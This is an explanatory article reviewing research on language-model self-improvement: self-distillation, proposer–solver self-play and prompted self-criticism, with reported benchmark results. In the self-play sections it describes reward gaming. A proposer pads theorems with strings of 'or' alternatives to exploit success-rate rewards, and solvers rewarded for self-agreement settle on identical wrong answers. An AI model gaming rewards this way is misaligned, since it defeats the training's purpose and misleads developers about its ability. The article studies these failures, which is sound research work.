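Here p_θ is the same language model in both lines, and only the teacher's prompt contains the solution. The student writes an attempt ŷ. The teacher writes nothing. Software runs the student's attempt through the model again, with the solution in the prompt, and records the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Training then minimizes

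L(θ) = E[ (1/|ŷ|) Σₙ D( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) ) ],

where |ŷ| is the number of tokens in the attempt and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. The version that worked best was the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵥ p_T(v) log(p_T(v)/p_S(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. Only the student changes, while the teacher keeps the model's initial weights.

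Suppose a problem's answer is 14, and at the last step the student assigns "14" and "12" a probability of 0.5 each. The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37, and training reduces it by raising the student's probability of "14". Training makes a correction like this at every position in the attempt, even if the attempt fails.

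Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and averaged their accuracy over three competitions: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME) and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best point | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
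| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

Self-distillation clearly beats GRPO for the smallest model. For the other two models, its advantage depends on picking the best point in training, since by step 100 both had fallen below GRPO's best result. However, self-distillation took much less compute. It used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

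A more powerful model wrote the reference solutions, so "self" refers to what scores each token, not to the source of the information. Imitating those solutions directly lowered accuracy in all three models, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the solutions' concise style, because it shortened the models' reasoning. They also found that teacher and student often differed more on connecting words than on mathematics. Accuracy collapsed during training without a cap on how much any one word could contribute.

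In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the teacher feedback instead of a reference solution. In one example, the student writes a program to return the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher scores the program again with this comment in its prompt, and its probabilities differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens where the mistake lies. In practice the feedback is usually an error message from running the code or a successful attempt at the same problem from the same batch, and both depend on an outside check.

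The algorithm Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Across two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% on four science subjects and a test of software tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Its responses were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's. On chemistry, SDPO raised Olmo3-7B-Instruct from 22.8% to 80.0%, while GRPO reached 56.7%. GRPO did better on biology with both models.

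SDPO still needs some successes to show the teacher. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, found that SDPO did much worse with only one attempt per problem, when the teacher had error messages but no correct solution. They had the model write an explanation of each failure and keep a list of lessons for the teacher's prompt. On a set of unfamiliar programming puzzles, this method reached 35.8% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for a version of SDPO. Self-reflection was useful as training material here, but a test of the program had already shown that the attempt was wrong.

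### Why the teacher can make reasoning worse

Shorter answers with higher accuracy look like better reasoning. However, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that SDPO made answers in mathematics shorter but less accurate. They attribute this to SDPO suppressing expressions of uncertainty.

They first gave a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's outputs, 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Unaided, it scored 30%, averaged 13,054 tokens and used about 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" per response. With a full solution in the prompt, it scored 98%, averaged 1,873 tokens and used about 9 such words. They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Training on the unaided responses changed little, but training on the responses written with a solution cut its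 AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 20.2%. Every answer in both sets was correct, so checking the answers could not have revealed the problem.

The model was learning to write as though it already had the solution, which it would not have in a test. SDPO caused a similar drop, lowering accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Responses became shorter and expressed less doubt in these experiments, so Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words associated with uncertainty, and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is evidence that using these words improves accuracy, but penalizing such common words could disrupt reasoning in other ways, and the responses became shorter here too.

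The researchers attribute the contrast between the mathematics and chemistry results to the range of problems. The chemistry data has only six main types of question, and the test questions come from the same types, so a model can learn a short routine for each. In mathematics, the model trained on about 14,000 different problems and was tested on others. In a separate comparison, models trained with SDPO on 128 problems or fewer learned quickly and wrote much less, but they did worst on unfamiliar tests.

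Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five models that write long reasoning before they answer. Training with full solutions in the teacher's prompt lowered the average score of all five. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, but OLMo-7B-Think fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. The loss appeared at limits of 32,000 or more, where they gained less from the extra room than the original models did.

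A control experiment suggests that the solution in the teacher's prompt causes the decline. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 39.2% when the larger Qwen3-8B taught it without seeing solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher saw them. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full working.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who improved the same Qwen3-1.7B. One important difference is that they switched off the student's long reasoning during training and switched it back on for the tests. When Kaur and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, its score stayed at 59% instead of falling to 53%. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues recorded a gain of only 0.2 points for this model at step 100. The procedure seems to avoid the harm without reliably improving the score.

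Kaur and colleagues call their proposed mechanism fork suppression. A fork is a point where several continuations are plausible, which they define as the most likely next token having a probability below 0.25. With a full solution in the prompt, the median share of forks in one model's reasoning fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. At one "but" that began a correction in a successful solution, the teacher gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did (a log ratio of −12.70). Training on that signal discourages the correction even though it led to the right answer. Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown fork suppression to be the main cause of the lower scores.

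### Does the teacher need the solution at all?

Both explanations assume that the teacher's knowledge of the solution drives the training. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by giving the teacher the solution to a different problem. They trained Qwen3-4B with long reasoning switched off in both roles, and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024:

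| Extra material in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 23.2% |
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra solution, reused every time | 35.8% |
| The same algebra solution with an error and a wrong answer | 36.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| Final answer to the same problem, without working | 18.7% |
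| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| Nothing | 1.2% |

The teacher did not need the solution to the student's problem, or even a correct solution to another one. Similarly, OLMo-2-1B learned how to lay out its work from incorrect sums. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial mathematical example changes how the teacher scores text in general, and that the student learns this change.

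The bottom rows of the table suggest that the training itself can harm the model. After training on the 1 + 1 example, the model's responses averaged 19,029 tokens, about three times as long as after training on the algebra solution. The physics examples made its answer formatting less reliable. A good example may therefore help partly by preventing overlong or badly formatted responses. Ichihara and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

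Qwen3-8B gained the most, rising from 28.5% to 55.8% using solutions to other problems. Yet Zhao and colleagues measured 75.8% on the same test for the same model without this training, with its long reasoning switched on. The training may have brought out part of an ability that was already available by changing a setting. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) lists a method, AntiSD, that reverses the objective in mathematics and pushes the student away from the teacher, which shows that the value of this signal is still unsettled.

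### Training slow reasoning into direct answers

The methods so far try to improve the reasoning a model writes, but in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu and colleagues used self-distillation to remove that written reasoning. They trained the model to give a slower method's answers directly on last-letter joining and several other tasks.

In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. It was right 56.1% of the time when it answered directly and 77.2% when it rephrased the question first. After distillation, its direct answers were right 75.7% of the time and used less than half as many tokens as rephrasing first. Training the model on its own direct answers gave only 54.5%, so in this case the improvement depended on the rephrasing and not just on extra training.

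Another task used trivia questions with a biased opinion in the prompt. The slow method first rewrites the prompt to remove the opinion, which raised accuracy from 51.6% to 76.0%. Distillation raised it to 81.3% and cut the average response from 147 tokens to 56. Distillation also helped on questions without the opinion, where the slow method had lowered accuracy. The model could also distill a third method, which splits the grading of other models' responses into parts and merges the results.

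The model could not learn to solve complex mathematics problems without writing out the steps. A plausible reason is that the tasks it did learn need much the same adjustment every time, such as reading the question properly or ignoring an opinion. For the coin questions, adding "Flip means reverse" and asking for a yes-or-no answer was enough to raise direct accuracy to 66.8%. A model can learn an adjustment like that once and apply it without writing anything down. A hard mathematics problem has its own intermediate results, which the model has to work out from scratch and keep available for later steps.

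Those results may not need to be in words. *System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to carry out many of its steps in its internal vectors, and to skip or shorten the easy ones. On GSM8K, it performed about as well as models fine-tuned to write a chain of thought, while generating 91% fewer tokens. A model may therefore need intermediate computation to solve school mathematics problems, but not need to write much of it out.

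## What happens when a model sets its own problems?

STaR, DeepSeek-R1 and most of the self-distillation experiments trained models on problems from existing collections. A fixed collection becomes less useful as a model improves, because the model solves more of the problems on every attempt, and GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts at a problem get the same score. Self-Instruct had GPT-3 invent tasks, but did not adjust their difficulty to what GPT-3 could already do. Self-play does adjust the difficulty. A model invents problems as the proposer and answers them as the solver, and the proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does.

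### The proposer and the solver

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both propose and solve problems, with Python as the outside check. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice, rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs, and otherwise records the output. As solver, the model then has to work out whichever of the program, input or output is missing.

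Suppose the program squares a number and the input is 4, so the output is 16. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the 4, and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the 16, and looks for an input. Both 4 and −4 are correct, because Python checks the answer by running the program on it. In an induction task, the solver gets a description and several inputs with their outputs, and writes a program that Python tests on further pairs. The researchers started the process with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

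In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use no outside check. They train two copies of a base model, one as proposer and one as solver. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver answers each one ten times. A program keeps the questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and reinforcement learning then rewards the solver for giving the majority answer.

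### Why middling difficulty pays

In Absolute Zero, let s be the share of the solver's attempts that Python finds correct. The proposer's reward is

1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

In R-Zero, let p be the share of the solver's answers that match its own majority answer. The reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Leaving out that penalty, the two formulas give:

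| s or p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong, because the solver would learn nothing from it. If each attempt scores 1 or 0 and the solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero at p = 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues justify their reward with a theoretical result that the distance between the current solver and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where β is a fixed training setting. This lower bound is highest at p = 0.5.

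The formulas differ on hard problems. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the reward is 0.9 in Absolute Zero and 0.2 in R-Zero. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for problems that the solver hardly ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

They also measure different things, since s is a rate of success and p is only a rate of agreement. (p cannot reach 0, because at least one attempt always gives the most common answer.) If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, p is 1 and the question gets no reward, although the solver could learn a lot from it. If five attempts agree on a wrong answer and the rest disagree, the question gets the full reward and the solver then trains on the wrong answer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to models that use tools on images, makes the related criticism that the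 reward measures how uncertain the solver is, not whether the problem would improve its use of tools.

### What the models gained

Absolute Zero used only programming tasks in self-play, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 27.5% to 38.4%, and the coding-specialized version's average from 23.9% to 39.1%. Their scores on programming tests rose by 3.2 and 5.0 points, respectively. Averaged over both subjects, the coding version beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points. On mathematics alone, several models trained on human-selected mathematics problems still scored higher, the best of them reaching 45.8%. Larger models gained more: coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved overall by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

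R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.1% on seven mathematics tests, and Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.2% to 54.7%. These are good results for a method with no outside check. But because the solver is trained on majority answers, the fair test is to compare it with the base model's own majority vote, and the main results do not include that comparison.

Training the proposer seems to help, though by varying amounts. On the *R-Zero* project page, the 4B model reaches 44.4% and the 8B model 51.9% with an untrained proposer, and training the proposer adds 4.7 and 2.8 points. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver lowered the score by 1.4 points. In a small replication posted on LessWrong, *reproducing absolute zero*, accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 points, while the proposer's rewards stayed low until step 180. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) instead keeps the proposer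 fixed and samples its problems to favour those that are hard for the current solver.

### Why R-Zero's gains reverse

R-Zero's 4B model peaked after three rounds, at step 45 of the solver's training, and had fallen to 46.5% by step 60. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round.

Wrong answers are the most obvious possible explanation. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to answer samples of the questions, and its answers matched the solver's majority answer 79% of the time in the first round but only 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, as intended. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right and 47% of the third round's. So the majority vote the solver depended on became less reliable as the problems got harder.

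But the error rate does not predict when the decline begins. In a separate check using Gemini, the 0.6B model was already at its peak when 70.6% of its training answers were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety in the self-generated data also contributes.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for this. They had GPT-4o compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84% during training. By the fifth round, the 4B model's score was 42.9%, almost back where it had started.

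R-Zero penalizes repetition only within a batch, and only by comparing wording. The proposer can therefore repeat the previous round's questions without penalty. It can also generate a question about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels without penalty, even when both need the same pair of equations. Self-Instruct's word-overlap filter also couldn't detect this second kind of repetition.

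Li and colleagues compare the reasoning in questions instead of the wording. A second model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another model converts the program into a vector. The proposer loses reward if the vector is close to those of past questions. The solver also reviews some old questions in each round. With these changes, the 4B model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6%, compared with 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds. Nothing outside the model checked the answers in either case, so a good part of R-Zero's decline seems to come from the choice of questions.

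Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, takes a similar approach with a map of the subject. The method, Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing competition problems into 128 groups by meaning and pays the proposer more for questions in neglected groups. If a group has n visits and the average is n̄, the reward is

g(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄)),

where g(p) depends on the solver's rate of agreement. A question in an unvisited group earns six times g(p), compared with about 2.8 times in a group with average traffic. Unlike R-Zero's reward, g peaks when 75% of answers agree, and it is zero below 50% or above 90%. Prism beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on one set of competition problems, AMC, and by 3.68 on another test, Minerva Math. Because its map comes from existing problems, it does not start from zero data.

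*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) also builds on R-Zero. According to Mishra, it gives the proposer a small pool of human-labelled examples, which delays the plateau but biases the questions towards the topics people chose.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

Checking that answers are correct does not ensure that the proposer sets useful problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied self-play in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, and tried to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323. For each unproved theorem, the proposer wrote a simpler related one for the solver to practise on.

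When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer began to write long, artificial statements. More than 80% of its theorems eventually ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Lean could check proofs of these theorems, and the solver proved many of them, but they were less useful as practice for the theorems that Bailey and colleagues wanted solved.

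Their remedy is a third role, the Guide. This is a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each proposed theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity. The proposer's reward is the product

(1 − s) × (Guide's score),

with s the solver's success rate. The first factor becomes zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. A convoluted theorem solved once in eight attempts, with a Guide score of 0.2, earns 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. A clean one solved half the time, with a score of 1, earns 0.5.

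Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The estimate with the Guide was about 7% above that for reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. The Guide's own contribution is fairly small, given that the estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers dropped some of the data. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered more. When the researchers removed this as well as the Guide, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning alone.

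With the Guide, a model's own judgement improves its training, but the model judges which problems are worth attempting, while Lean still checks whether a proof is right. The researchers also had to read the generated problems during a long trial run and rewrite the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they saw.

A solver can also stall the process. Under a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the solver's attempts at each problem became almost identical, and success rates clustered at 0 and 1. The proposer gets no reward at those rates, so it stopped learning.

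### Which problems get in, and what earns a reward

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separate two safeguards that Absolute Zero combines, the gate and the reward. The gate admits a problem to the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. The reward can depend on the true output or on the model's own assessment.

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the outputs of Python programs. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreement among its own attempts. In the second case, if 12 of its 16 attempts gave the same output, each of those 12 received a reward of 12/16, or 0.75, whether or not the output was right. The proposer received more reward when the solver did badly, measured against either the true output or the proposer's own answer. They repeated the experiment in a small invented language of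 15 operations, in which every valid problem has exactly one whole-number answer.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python accuracy | Invented language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | | 14% | 53% |
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Self-agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Self-agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
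| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Self-agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, the solver improved even when neither reward used the true output. The gate is still a limited outside check, because it confirms that a question has a stable answer but doesn't give the solver that answer.

With the gate off, a solver rewarded for self-agreement can earn the maximum by giving the same wrong answer every time. Once all 16 attempts agree, their scores are equal, so training can't correct the error. On Python, self-agreement reached nearly 100% within about 200 steps while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Solvers rewarded for the true output also failed, but because the pool filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, which left no dependable answer to learn.

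Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. That holds for Python, but in the invented language a truthful reward for the solver prevented collapse even without a gate, although the solver didn't clearly improve.

Their strangest finding, which they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox, is that giving the proposer access to the truth made the collapse on Python faster when the solver was rewarded for self-agreement. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver comes to agree with itself more quickly. Because the solver is rewarded for agreement whether or not its answer is right, better questions only make it converge faster on wrong answers.

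This is plausible but not settled. Elsewhere the same paper attributes the high rewards for bad data to the fact that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, which suggests the opposite. The paradox also concerns speed rather than the final result, since both Python runs ended near zero. In the invented language, the solver whose proposer had access to the truth reached higher final accuracy, 38% versus 18%.

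When the gate let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, self-agreement began to diverge from accuracy on the training problems, but test accuracy barely moved. Test accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through 20% of these programs, but it was 0.4% at 40%, so a developer who watched only the test score would have had little warning.

Learning can stop even when a perfect filter decides which problems enter the pool. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered it, because hardly any were suitably difficult for the solver. As the solver reused old problems, its progress slowed and then stopped.

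### Optimization problems with a program as judge

The most convincing application outside programming and formal proof is OPT-Zero, from *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its task is to turn a practical optimization problem, described in words, into equations and code that standard software such as Gurobi can solve.

Suppose a bakery earns €3 on a loaf and €5 on a cake, its oven holds four items, and at most three can be cakes. The proposer writes this description along with the equations and code. Gurobi solves the equations and finds the best profit, €18, from three cakes and one loaf. The solver receives only the description and has to write its own equations and code. If it omits the limit on cakes, its answer is €20 and it loses most of the reward.

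OPT-Zero's proposer receives a reward that is the product of three factors: whether the problem has an optimal solution, whether the proposer's own code finds it, and whether the problem has enough structure, such as constraints that share variables. The reward does not depend directly on whether the solver fails. After each round, OPT-Zero uses the problems of medium difficulty for the solver to set the target for structure. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this reward worked better than one based on the solver's success rate, which fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that success rates alone are easy to exploit.

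OPT-Zero used no curated training data, yet its average score over six tests matched or beat those of leading methods trained on 10,000 to 200,000 examples. It also adapted better to unfamiliar settings. As in Absolute Zero, one model both sets and solves the problems. When Huang and colleagues tried sharing one model in R-Zero, its score peaked after the first round, and its majority answers were less accurate from the start, at 63% compared with 71% for separate models. An outside check may make sharing safe, though no experiment has tested this directly.

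Gurobi checks the equations but not whether the story matches them. If the proposer's description of the bakery left out the limit on cakes, a solver that correctly answered €20 would lose reward. A capable proposer may rarely make such mistakes, but Gurobi cannot detect them.

### Do self-set problems teach anything extra?

Problems that a model sets itself have two possible advantages over fixed ones. They can get harder as the model improves, and working on them can prepare it for problems that it can't yet solve at all.

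Bailey and colleagues come closest to isolating these effects, because they compare reinforcement learning on fixed theorems with and without self-set ones, using the same proof checker and the same training method for the solver. Performance reached a higher ceiling with the self-set theorems, which is good evidence that they help. When the proposer was frozen, self-play still beat reinforcement learning alone, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer produced, leaving fewer useful problems to practise on. So training the proposer alongside the solver seems to matter over a long run.

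The evidence for stepping stones is less clear. Self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never solved. However, self-play had 8 million attempts and reinforcement learning had 4 million. The comparison also includes only theorems that reinforcement learning failed on, which guarantees it a score of zero, and a second run would probably have solved some of them. All these theorems were also used in training, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model reasons about new ones.

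Other comparisons differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a model setting its own problems. Zhao and colleagues point out that Absolute Zero raised mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while models trained on human-selected programming problems gained only 0.65 on average. But the models trained on human-selected problems practised different tasks, and many began from versions of Qwen that were already much better at mathematics and had less room to improve.

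Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on human-labelled mathematics problems. Across the same seven tests, this model scored about half a point higher than the one trained with R-Zero, so the self-set problems were nearly as good as the human ones. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human problems added 2.35 points over the human problems alone for the 4B model, and 3.69 points for the 8B model. The two kinds of problem may teach different things, or the models may simply have benefited from more training.

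Absolute Zero produced some behaviour that looks deliberate. In abduction tasks, the model tried an input, worked through the program in writing, and tried another input if the output didn't match. Its responses to these tasks also grew the most during training, but trial and error takes more lines than following a program once. Training on fixed abduction problems might have produced the same habit. A direct test of whether the habit depends on self-play would save all the problems from one self-play run and train a fresh copy of the model on them in random order, with the same number of attempts. None of these studies reports such a test.

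## Does asking a model to criticise its answer improve it?

Unlike self-training and self-play, which change a model's weights, prompted self-criticism changes only the model's input. Software puts the model's answer back into a prompt, asks for a critique, and then asks for a better answer. Training a model to revise well is a separate matter, as are revisions that appear unprompted within a chain of thought. Two papers from March 2023 became the standard examples of prompted self-criticism, and their methods differ in how much feedback the model gets on whether its answer was right.

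### Two loops

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) use one model with three prompts. One prompt asks for an answer y₀ to an input x, and another asks for a critique c₀ of that answer. A third gives the model everything so far and asks for a new version:

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, c₀, …, yₜ, cₜ),

where M is the model. The critique and the new version repeat up to four times, or until the model's own feedback indicates that it should stop. Worked examples in the prompt encourage critiques that name a particular fault and a remedy. Asked for code to add the numbers from 1 to N, for instance, the model wrote a loop. Its critique called the loop slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version used. This is intrinsic self-correction, with no outside check.

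*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an evaluator, which checks whether an attempt succeeded, and a memory, which carries critiques into the next attempt. In one simulated household task, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, failed to use the lamp, and received a failure signal. It then wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded.

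The evaluator varies by task:

- On HotpotQA, a program compares each answer with the known one, and the model retries only the questions it got wrong.
- In the household tasks, a simple rule calls for reflection when the model gets the same response to the same action more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions. In another version, a language model makes this judgement.
- In programming, the model writes up to six tests, and a computer runs its code against them. The run itself is an outside check, but the expected results are the model's own guesses.

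### Where the early gains came from

Self-Refine produced large gains on most of its seven tasks. These are five of them:

| Task | ChatGPT, first answer | ChatGPT, refined | GPT-4, first answer | GPT-4, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 11.4 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 40.1 | 59.9 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Fitting 20–30 given concepts into a text | 44.0 | 67.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
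| Making code faster | 23.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The first two rows measure preference. On such tasks, some evidence suggests that self-criticism beats extra attempts, since people preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four of its independent first drafts. The comparison slightly favours refinement, because two or more rounds take at least five calls to the model, compared with four for the drafts.

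Self-criticism barely improved results in mathematics. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although a quarter of them were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from mathematics and code optimization in which refinement had failed. The critique misplaced the error in 33% of these cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled a good critique in only 6%.

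Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68% to 80% on 100 HotpotQA questions, with the relevant articles supplied. The model retried only answers that a program had marked wrong, so the score could not fall and doesn't measure how often reflection turns a right answer into a wrong one. Still, the written critique seemed to help. It added eight points over simply showing the model its previous attempt, and models that retried without reflecting solved none of the questions they had first failed.

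The programming results are more informative because the model had no answer key. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues trace the difference to the quality of the tests the model wrote. Of the programs that passed all of these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, where the model often stopped revising too early.

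They also removed each part of the method in turn, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and written reflection. With tests but no reflection it stayed at 60%, and with reflection but no tests it fell to 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, so this is suggestive at best. But like the mathematics result from Self-Refine, it suggests that a critique is useful once something else has established that the answer is wrong.

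### Taking away the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models improve their answers by criticising them. They ran up to two rounds of critique and revision, first with a program that stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right, and then without it.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with known answers | Revised twice, without them |
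|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain in the middle column becomes a loss in the last column. Guessing could also account for some of the gains, because CommonsenseQA questions have five options and telling a model its answer is wrong rules one out. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options, one round would have corrected a quarter of the 24.2% it got wrong and a second round a third of the rest, raising its score to 87.9%. It actually scored 89.7%. The same guessing would have raised GPT-4's score to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached by reflecting.

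GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA may have fallen so sharply without known answers because the test's wrong options usually have some connection to the question, so a prompt that asks for problems can push the model towards another option. On GSM8K, the model kept its first answer about 75% of the time, but when it changed its answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

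How much accuracy falls depends on the model and the wording of the critique prompt. Llama-2 fell from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K. With the gentlest of three critique prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which is one question out of the 200 in each sample. For the stronger models, it is safer to conclude that revision did not help than that it reliably hurt.

Huang and colleagues also compared multi-agent debate with majority voting, using the same number of responses for each. In the debate, three copies of ChatGPT answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds, or nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Intrinsic self-correction, in which one model criticises its own answer, hardly needed such a comparison, because it used three to five calls and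 usually did worse than a single call.

Huang and colleagues' third criticism concerns the prompts used in one of Self-Refine's biggest successes, the task of fitting many concepts into a text. The critique prompt explained the requirements more fully than the prompt for the first draft. In their tests with the original first prompt, Self-Refine's seven-call loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and adding the loop lowered the score to 75.1. So at least part of Self-Refine's gain came from fuller instructions, which a user can give at the start.

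### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Revising an answer takes at least two skills, finding mistakes and correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured these separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of thought by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first mistake in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were.

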